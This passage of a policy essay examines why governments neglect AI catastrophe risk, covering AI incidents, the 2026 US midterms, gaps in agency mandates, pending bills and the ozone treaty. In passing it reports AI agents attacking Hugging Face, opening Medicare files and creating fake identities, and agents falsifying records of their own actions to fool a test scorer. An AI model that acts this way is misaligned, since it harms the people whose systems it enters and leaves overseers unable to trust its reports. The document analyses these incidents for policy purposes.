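There is weaker evidence that incidents changed what people believe, since the Reuters/Ipsos figures on AI getting out of control hardly moved. The people who reacted most strongly, such as AI company employees and Amodei, were mostly worried already, as Elmore's account would predict. The attack seems to have given them a reason to act sooner more than it won over sceptics.

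People may also get used to incidents, as they did to data breaches. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Even one such case would have startled people a few years earlier.

### Too small or too late

An incident can be too small to persuade people or so large that it leaves little time to respond. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that almost no incidents may fall in between. An AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any attempt they stop will come from a weaker system. Sceptics can then cite that weakness as a reason not to worry.

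The faster AI improves, the more serious this problem is. If its abilities grow over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there should be many increasingly serious failures, and societies can respond to each one. If AI goes from clumsy to unstoppable in a year or two, there may be only one or two useful warnings, and the Hugging Face attack could have been one of them.

Legislation takes time even after a successful warning. If Congress responded to the attack as quickly as it did to the *Exxon Valdez* spill, it would pass a law in December 2027. Amodei feared that agents might take over the internet by September 2027 at the latest. Even that fairly prompt law would come three months too late, and companies would then need time to comply. If Amodei's date is several years too early, Congress still has time. Companies can act faster, as OpenAI did when it paused training within a month,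 but they can also resume whenever they choose.

Later incidents may be harder to detect. METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had falsified records of their own actions to fool a test's automatic scorer. Human investigators rely on the same records, and more skilful agents could do greater damage while leaving less evidence of it.

A larger disaster would persuade more people, but it could also make governments less able to act. During a severe pandemic that someone had started with AI's help, ministers would be occupied with hospitals and food supplies. AI companies could keep building more powerful models, and the public might support this if those models were helping to find a vaccine.

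## Do elections reward politicians for acting on AI risk?

The US midterm elections on 3 November 2026 came less than four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they are an early test of the prediction that politicians gain little from preventing a catastrophe.

As Drezner observed, leaders get almost no credit for preventing a disaster. But voters may well notice what the precaution costs. A senator up for re-election in 2028 who passes a law that stops an AI disaster in 2031 will have to defend the law's costs before it brings any benefit. An opponent can call the law a waste of money, and nobody can prove otherwise.

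Voters also have little reason to find out who is right. Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that ignorance about politics can be rational, because learning takes time and one vote almost never decides an election. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Jones's method values a one-percentage-point cut in a person's risk of dying from AI at $100,000. If one candidate would deliver that cut for everyone, a voter's own expected gain from choosing that candidate would be about a sixth of a cent at those odds, too little to justify an evening spent reading about AI policy.

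The same vote would be worth about $550,000 to a voter who counted the benefit to all 330 million Americans, so the argument applies only to fairly selfish voters. Ignorance also doesn't always lead to inaction. The economist Bryan Caplan points out that a mistaken vote does almost no harm to the person who casts it, so people can vote for whatever feels right. Voters who dislike AI companies can support rules against them without checking whether the rules would prevent a disaster.

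### Relief and preparedness

Governments spend money both before and after natural disasters, so researchers can check which spending voters reward. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending was mostly direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness spending funded measures such as flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake plans. The study compared each county with itself across elections, so that a county's usual loyalties would not distort the result, and adjusted for nationwide swings.

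Relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending on average did not, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. More than $7 of that benefit came within a single election cycle, so delay can't fully explain why voters didn't reward it. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may also give more credit for a relief cheque to their own household than for a flood wall that protects everyone nearby. Their other suggested reasons are that journalists cover rescues more than drainage works, and that people who stay dry can't see how bad the flood would have been without the wall.

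Voters outside the United States also reward disaster relief. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) found that the German government's response to the Elbe flood of August 2002 raised the ruling Social Democrats' vote by about 7 percentage points in the affected areas in the election a month later. About a quarter of that gain lasted until the 2005 election, and none remained by 2009. They did not test whether Germans reward preparedness.

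Voters may like prevention more than Healy and Malhotra's result implies. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) ran two large surveys of Americans and found that a large majority wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also rewarded imaginary candidates more for prevention than for relief. Real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

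The two findings are compatible. Gilens and colleagues told people what the candidates had spent, whereas most voters in the counties Healy and Malhotra studied had probably never heard of the preparedness programmes. If missing information is the problem, politicians could win votes by publicising their work on prevention. Many may not try, because they misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite earlier research which found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. AI safety laws should be easier to publicise than flood walls because AI is often in the news, but voters still wouldn't see any disaster those laws prevented.

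### How much AI mattered to voters

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called data centres a "crucial" (23 per cent) or "major" (33 per cent) factor in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the same poll thought AI would do society more harm than good.

Other pollsters seemed to find that AI hardly mattered at all:

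| Pollster | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much did data centres affect your vote? | Crucial for 23%, major for 33% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, eve of the election | How important is limiting data centres? | Very important or most important for 42% |
| Gallup | How important are these 11 issues? | AI and data centres came 10th, ahead of climate change |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Which issue matters most to your vote? | AI and data centres for under 1% |
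| Cygnal, a Republican polling firm | What drove your vote? | AI for 1%, the lowest of any option |

The results differ mainly because voters were asked different questions. In the exit poll, they could call as many issues "major" as they liked. CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major issue, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, so 56 per cent for AI is not high by comparison. When voters had to choose one issue, almost nobody chose AI. Jain's poll in the early summer had found a similar gap between how many people worried about AI and how many made it a priority.

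The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, reports exit polls in which 55 per cent of voters in Ohio, 57 per cent in Texas and 53 per cent in Mississippi said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. Democrats in Ohio and Texas had made data centres central to their campaigns, but voters there were about as likely to mention the issue as voters nationally. Either the concern had already spread across the country or the local campaigning added little to it.

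Voters who rank AI low may still want something done about it. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election. Respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician could take these answers to mean that voters would accept AI regulation, but not that regulating AI would win votes.

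### The vote against data centres

Voters had a more direct say on data centres, through local ballot measures. According to Mills, the side opposing development won 40 of the 41 contests. The measures ranged from outright bans to rules requiring approval for new sites, and Cato Institute researchers count 21 of the successful ones in Ohio. Such measures usually reach the ballot because someone local has organised against a data centre, so we can't infer from the results how the average American town would have voted.

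These votes do show that people will vote for prevention, since many of the voters stopped data centres before they were built. A ballot measure avoids the problem that Healy and Malhotra found because people vote only on the precaution, whereas a voter choosing a candidate has to notice it among dozens of other issues. But data centres are also an easy hazard to understand. People can visit one in the next county, hear the noise and ask the neighbours about their electricity bills.

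Opinion on data centres changed quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which Americans were evenly split. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults, taken eleven months later, in which 65 per cent opposed having data centres in their community, as did 52 per cent of Republicans.

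Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but during the campaign he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who said the pause existed "in name only". MPR News (2026) reported in September that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements mentioning data centres. Both parties made largely the same case, that data centres got too many tax breaks and drove up electricity bills.

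### Money for and against AI rules

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation itself. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic and Dario Amodei, supports stricter rules. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants lighter ones. NDTV Profit gives their records shortly after the election:

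| Network | Spending | Candidates for Congress who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races still undecided |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI, so their wins don't show that voters preferred the group's position. A group that backs 48 people who are going to win anyway will have an excellent record without changing any result. Such donations can still be useful to the industry, because a grateful member of Congress may help block or weaken a bill later.

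Both networks mostly avoided close races in the autumn. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records to show that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. One exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

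The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June, which Alex Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him.

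Bores's defeat is weak evidence about whether voters wanted AI safety, because Lasher had campaigned on it too. The attack on Bores does suggest that becoming known for AI safety can attract powerful enemies, which might discourage other politicians. Leading the Future also lost some support over the attack. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and another major donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

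Two other authors of state AI laws won seats in the House with Public First's help. Scott Wiener (not the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener) wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 in California. His San Francisco district is safely Democratic, so he was unlikely to lose it to an opponent of AI rules. Manny Rutinel made his work on AI a central part of his campaign and won in Colorado's 8th district, which had been among the closest in the country in 2022 and 2024. But Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, addressed discrimination when companies use AI to make decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. Rutinel's victory is therefore better evidence that a candidate can run on regulating AI than that voters reward precautions against catastrophe.

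Public First's spending counts against the prediction in one respect, because politicians who backed precautions gained tens of millions of dollars in support before any catastrophe had happened. Backing flood defences has probably never brought a politician that kind of support before a flood. But the money came from a small group of people who already cared about the risk, and some of them could withdraw it as suddenly as Brockman did. Public First also lost the race where it spent the most.

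### What were voters rewarding?

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of them had campaigned against data centres or technology companies. Most of those candidates would probably have done well anyway. Trump's approval rating among voters was 38 per cent, which CBS News said was on course to be the lowest for any president at a midterm election. The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House* reports that 43 per cent of voters in House races said they were voting to oppose him and 16 per cent to support him. Fuel prices had also surged since the start of the war with Iran. An Ohioan who voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate seat there, may have been angry about data centres, petrol or the president, and we can't tell which from the result.

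In the Talking Points Memo survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democrats for Congress, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. That makes it less likely that the link exists simply because Democrats dislike data centres. But two people with the same party and ideology can differ in how much they dislike Trump, and someone who turned against him may have turned against data centres because he promoted them. The survey also measured people's voting intentions in August, not how they voted.

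A fairer test of whether the issue won votes would compare Democrats with one another. If those who campaigned hard against data centres gained more votes than Democrats in similar districts who barely mentioned the issue, the national mood could not explain the difference, because it helped both groups.

Even if politicians were proven to gain votes by opposing data centres, those votes would not be a reward for preventing catastrophe. When opponents explained their reasons in their own words in the August survey, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Another 13 per cent expressed general distrust of AI or its makers. Some of them may have been worried about losing control of AI, but the example the researchers quote, a wish for AI to be "better regulated" and "proven safe", could refer to almost any harm.

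On the eve of the election, a Reuters/Ipsos poll also found that 93 per cent of Democrats and 71 per cent of Republicans thought it inappropriate for billionaires to give tens of millions of dollars to influence elections (*Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections*, 2026). Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at a public discussion that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" to do with AI. He said they felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control.

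Jon Ossoff's victory speech shows how hard these motives are to distinguish. The Georgia senator, who won re-election with 59 per cent of the vote, said that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their AI could cause human extinction. A listener could cheer that line out of fear of extinction or dislike of billionaires. The exit polls don't distinguish the two either. Someone who says AI will do more harm than good may be thinking of unemployment, cheating in schools or the end of humanity, and the question about data centres did not cover why they mattered to voters.

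Pollsters could separate these motives by showing people pairs of imaginary candidates and randomly varying what each promises on electricity bills, jobs, political donations and loss of control. If a promise to prevent a catastrophe won support whatever else the candidate promised, the electoral explanation would look much weaker. As things stand, the midterms show that candidates could criticise the AI industry without obvious harm to their chances, and that many expected to gain by it.

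### Do nearer worries help or get in the way?

Politicians who act on voters' other concerns about AI might also protect them from catastrophe. A politician who wins by attacking data centres has a reason to hire staff who understand AI and to hold hearings on the companies. Some laws can also address both everyday harms and catastrophic ones. An independent auditor who checks whether a chatbot endangers children could also check whether the underlying model deceives its developers, and a duty to report incidents is useful whether an agent steals credit card numbers or attacks a power grid. NDTV Profit quotes Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat whom Public First supported, promising to regulate chatbots and demanding federal technical standards for generative AI.

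Limits on data centres might slow frontier AI directly, whatever voters' reasons for supporting them, since companies need huge numbers of chips to train it. But if a town refuses a data centre, the company may just build it in the next county or abroad. Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia, according to the Cato Institute. Local bans could therefore raise the cost of computing without making any model safer.

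More immediate worries could also use up the time and political will that catastrophe policy needs. Hoes and Gilardi found that people can worry about present and future harms at the same time, but Congress has limited time to debate legislation. A member who has voted to lower electricity bills can take credit with voters for standing up to the AI industry, and few voters will ask what the law does about rogue AI agents.

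Something like this happened with nuclear weapons. In the 1950s and early 1960s, people were alarmed to learn that radioactive fallout from weapons tests was getting into milk. Their alarm helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere. The nuclear powers that signed it moved their tests underground and went on building weapons, but public pressure for disarmament weakened once the fallout, the most visible harm, was gone.

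The closest equivalent for AI would be a deal in which companies paid for their own power, used less water and built away from towns. That would address most of the complaints in the August survey and leave many voters little reason to object. But it would do nothing about a model that attacks other companies' computers. So politicians who want stronger safety rules have some reason to attach them to popular measures on electricity bills and jobs now, while voters are still angry about both.

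## Who in government is responsible for preventing an AI catastrophe?

The fifth prediction of catastrophe-neglect theory is that no government agency will be responsible for preventing an AI catastrophe. This can happen even if every official involved believes that AI is dangerous. A politician who promises voters tighter control of AI may then have no agency to carry out the promise.

James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) helps explain why agencies may not take on AI risk. Agencies like to control their own work, so they defend their existing missions and avoid tasks that could damage the agency. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the FBI away from drug cases partly because he feared that dealers would corrupt his agents. Preventing an AI catastrophe is also unattractive work, because few agencies have staff who understand frontier models, nobody would notice a success, and a failure could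 be the worst in history.

Officials also tend to get more blame for harm they visibly caused than for harm they failed to prevent. A drug regulator that approves a dangerous medicine has to face the victims' families, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths that a faster approval would have prevented. This makes drug regulators cautious, because no medicine goes on sale until they approve it.

An agency with no duty to approve AI models has the opposite incentive, which is to leave them alone. If it does nothing and a model causes a disaster, it can say that regulating models was never its job. If it tries to stop a model, the developer will complain at once, and the public may never learn whether the danger was real. A legal duty to approve models could therefore make the same officials behave differently.

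Risks that cross agency boundaries are the easiest to leave to someone else. In early 2000 the CIA learned that a man it knew as an al-Qaeda operative had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI, which handled terrorism inside the country, did not start looking for him until late August 2001, and he was one of the hijackers on 11 September. The 9/11 Commission concluded that nobody had been firmly in charge of the case. An AI catastrophe could cross even more boundaries. If someone used a commercial model to design a virus, the departments responsible for trade, health, intelligence and defence would each see only part of the problem.

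### Four questions that reveal a mandate gap

Four questions show whether a risk has an owner: who must watch for it, who may demand information, who may stop a dangerous model, and who leads in an emergency. An institute that watches for a risk only because a minister asked it to can lose the task at the next reshuffle. One that has no right to demand information gets whatever the companies choose to give. In December 2026 the answers for AI were roughly these:

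| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must watch for the risk?** | No agency under a federal AI law. An executive order has the National Security Agency assess models' hacking ability. | The AI Security Institute, on ministers' instructions and not under a statute | The AI Office, by law | The Cyberspace Administration and several ministries, mainly for public services |
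| **Who may demand information?** | No federal AI safety regulator. California requires some reports. | Nobody has a power specific to frontier models | The AI Office, which can seek fines | The same regulators |
| **Who may stop a model?** | Nobody under a federal AI safety law | No AI regulator. Ministers have general emergency powers. | The European Commission, within the EU market | The Cyberspace Administration can suspend a public service |
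| **Who leads in an emergency?** | It depends on the harm. The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA share the response to cyberattacks. | The government's crisis committee, COBR, and a lead department | National governments, with EU bodies coordinating | The national leadership, under an emergency plan that has covered AI since 2025 |

The European Union comes closest to having a body responsible for preventing an AI catastrophe. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, and make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. Developers of the most powerful models are expected to assess several dangers, including loss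 of control. The EU adopted these powers before any AI catastrophe, which counts against catastrophe-neglect theory's prediction.

But the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market. A company can train a model in California and use it there for months before selling it in Europe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on an unreleased model. Even the Commission's toughest order would not stop a model from running in the United States. An American developer might fix the model to keep its European customers, so the Commission's power is useful, but much less useful than the power to stop the model everywhere.

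Britain's AI Security Institute has unusual expertise, and developers let it test some models before release, though no law obliges them to. Ministers could make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but they would first have to accept that an emergency was happening or about to happen, which is hard when the only evidence is a bad test result.

China has clear powers over AI products, but its regulators have mostly looked for dangers other than catastrophe. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must register many public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration, which can have a service suspended. The rules mostly cover what chatbots say and how companies handle data, and they exempt models not offered to the public in mainland China. An official trained to look for banned political opinions may not notice that a model is deceiving its developers.

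### What the US government requires before a release

Formally, the US government does not require developers to get approval for their AI models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary system. A developer can choose to show certain models to the government first, up to 30 days ahead of its other trusted partners. By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

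The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, has the central role. Its director sets the standard for a classified test of how good models are at hacking and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

Some observers think this already works as an approval system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter *Transformer*, that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) also says, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, that the government is using a secret framework to evaluate which models companies can release. Outsiders can't easily check this. The non-profit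 Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for details (Hale (2026), *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government then released 132 pages of records, but Marcus thought they revealed very little.

A voluntary review can become compulsory in practice. A developer that wants federal contracts has good reason not to anger the government, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that doing so can harm a company. Developers of models that are very good at hacking now probably wait for the government's agreement before releasing them, though no AI law requires this. A company could refuse, and it is unclear what officials could do about it.

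Even if every company cooperates, the review misses a lot. It selects models by their hacking ability, so a model that could help design a biological virus might not be reviewed. It is also timed to a model's release, so it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest thing to a civilian AI safety agency. It tests models by agreement with their developers. A draft bill from June would write CAISI into law and give it its own funding, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Another bill, described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct it to monitor how far AI systems can carry out the research that produces their successors. Congress has not yet required any agency to do this monitoring.

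### A task force without a law

The voluntary White House accord is one page long. It commits the six companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, outside auditors, and oversight by the board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls super intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Force has until 1 February 2027 to recommend what the government should do.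 At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to examine several kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability" (RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)).

Clayton says the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, he said, the government immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. He is also considering requiring companies to report such incidents. But the Force has no law of its own to enforce, so a company that misses its 31 December deadline for hiring external auditors will face embarrassment and perhaps Trump's displeasure.

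The Force also has two jobs that can conflict, because Trump set it up to make sure America continues to lead the world in AI. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar combination of jobs. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress voted in 1974 to split it up, after critics complained that it put promotion first.

The auditors' powers depend on what the companies allow. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, and said these met its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the terms fell short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, as one researcher told Boise State Public Radio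 (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. These assessors may therefore help to answer the first two questions, who watches and who gets information, but they have no authority to stop a model.

### What the states can do

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed frontier safety laws. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not let California stop a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reports and creates a new office in the state's financial regulator.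 Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that an early federal proposal would have replaced all three laws.

The California and New York laws leave out many warning signs. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, except when a model deceives its developer to escape control. Still, California has gone further than the federal government, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. The federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

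### Three bills that would create an owner

By early December members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much the regulator would do:

| Bill | Who would test models? | What could the government block? |
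|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Any model that seems unacceptably dangerous. Models would also have to meet federal safety standards. |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Any advanced model, because none could come out without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

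The MONITOR Act would do the most to change officials' incentives. The regulator would have to approve a model before its release, so it would share the blame if the model went wrong, as a drug regulator does. The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of what happens inside companies. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three.

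Under the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, the government's power to act depended heavily on the definition of catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face attack caused neither level of harm. Companies would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and most of the triggers for a report did not require any harm. As *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, the government would have learned about many incidents but been able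 to act only on large events.

None of the bills has passed, so their start dates depend on Congress. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law on 1 July 2027, those measures would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before Trump's term ends.

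A badly written law could be worse than none. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

Other bills would give the job to different agencies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. But it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

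The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review models for 30 days, or 60 with an extension, according to MeriTalk. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model, even if the review was late because the agency was overworked. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to wait for approval.

### Committees that guard their territory

Responsibility for AI is also divided among committees in Congress. In June two House members drafted the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bill covering research, cybersecurity, education, jobs and frontier safety. Saxena reports that as many as eight committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it, so the two members split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The Science Committee approved its share in July, but by mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor. Jay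 Obernolte, one of the two members, called it "a frustratingly slow process".

A select committee on AI could consider the whole subject at once. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker when the Democrats take over the House in January, had not ruled one out as of October. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a *Semafor* article cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea.

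The bureaucratic explanation predicts this without assuming that anyone doubts the danger. A committee leader may be eager to regulate AI and also want to be the one who does it. Members can also reasonably argue against creating a new committee, since existing ones have experienced staff and a new one would take months to set up. But while several committees compete for the issue, none is accountable for a failure to act.

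### The Medicare files

An OpenAI agent opened files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and months passed before anyone told Australia. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to find out what its agent had done. It is also unclear whose job it was to tell Australia.

Australia's breach-notification law puts the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, which cannot report a breach it does not know about. California's law sends reports to a state office, and may not require one if an agent opens files without causing death, injury or loss of property. No American AI law made a federal agency responsible for warning a foreign government. Each rule makes some sense alone, but together they allowed an agent to enter a government system without that government knowing.

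The notification law that Microsoft's president proposed in October would close this gap by placing a clear duty on the company most likely to know. It would not require one central agency.

### Would several agencies be safer than one?

There are reasonable arguments against making a single agency responsible for preventing an AI catastrophe. Companies can concentrate their lobbying on it, and if it makes a mistake, there may be nobody else to correct it. A paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology warns of regulatory capture and of rules that protect large companies from competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists raises a similar concern about the NSA. When the agency both designs a test and grades the results, nobody outside can catch its errors.

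For example, when a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union a day later. The American regulator, which had relied on Boeing's own staff for much of the certification work, followed a day after that. Passengers in most of the world were safer because other regulators did not have to wait for the American one.

Whether overlap helps depends on what each agency can do alone. Suppose three agencies each have a 70 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous model, and judge independently. If any one of them can block it, the model gets past all three 2.7 per cent of the time. If all three must agree to block it, it gets through about 66 per cent of the time. But letting any one agency block a model also means that more safe models are blocked. If each agency wrongly judges one safe model in ten to be dangerous, at least one of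 them will block a safe model 27 per cent of the time.

These figures overstate the benefit of overlapping responsibility, because real agencies seldom judge independently. Three agencies that read the same company's safety report will probably make the same mistake. In his work on nuclear security, the political scientist Scott Sagan has also warned that adding guards can make everyone less careful if each relies on the others.

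In December 2026, the United States gains little from having overlapping AI overseers. The NSA, CAISI, the Super Intelligence Force, California and the companies' own auditors can all look for danger, but none has clear legal power to stop a model. The Federation of American Scientists suggests adding independent research centres as assessors while leaving the final decision to federal agencies. That would add more people to catch mistakes while keeping it clear who has to decide.

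Overlap between agencies is least useful in an emergency. Two agencies that test the same model can take a week to compare results and discuss their disagreements. But if rogue agents were spreading through hospital computers, one agency might want to disconnect the machines at once while another wanted to keep them running to trace the attack, and the hospitals would need to know which agency to obey.

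## Which conditions behind past efforts against catastrophe does AI meet?

Societies have sometimes acted against a great danger before it did its worst, and they did not always need a single agency in charge to do so. Five examples are the treaty that protected the ozone layer, the search for dangerous asteroids, the repair of computers before the year 2000, the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the limits that biologists placed on their own experiments in 1975. If these efforts had conditions in common, the prospects for similar action on AI risk may depend on whether AI meets them.

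### The ozone layer

In the mid-1970s the United States used almost half of the world's CFCs. After the first warnings in 1974, Americans more than halved their purchases of aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the government banned most sprays containing CFCs. European governments refused to follow. Britain in particular wanted to protect its producer, Imperial Chemical Industries.

Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States pushed for a treaty mainly because it was a bargain. He uses the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates, as reported by the economist Scott Barrett:

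| | No controls | The US acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the US (1985 dollars) | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the US (1985 dollars) | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Acting alone would mostly have delayed the damage, but on these figures the delay was still worth 65 times its cost. The agency expected that without controls, more than 5 million Americans would die of skin cancer by 2165. It may have had an interest in making the treaty look good, but Sunstein found no systematic analysis from the late 1980s that reached the opposite conclusion.

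Several developments led to the decision. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the following year an international scientific assessment concluded that growing CFC use would cause large ozone losses. DuPont was making progress on substitutes. The Reagan administration's budget office resisted strict controls until the president's economic advisers found that the benefits far outweighed the costs.

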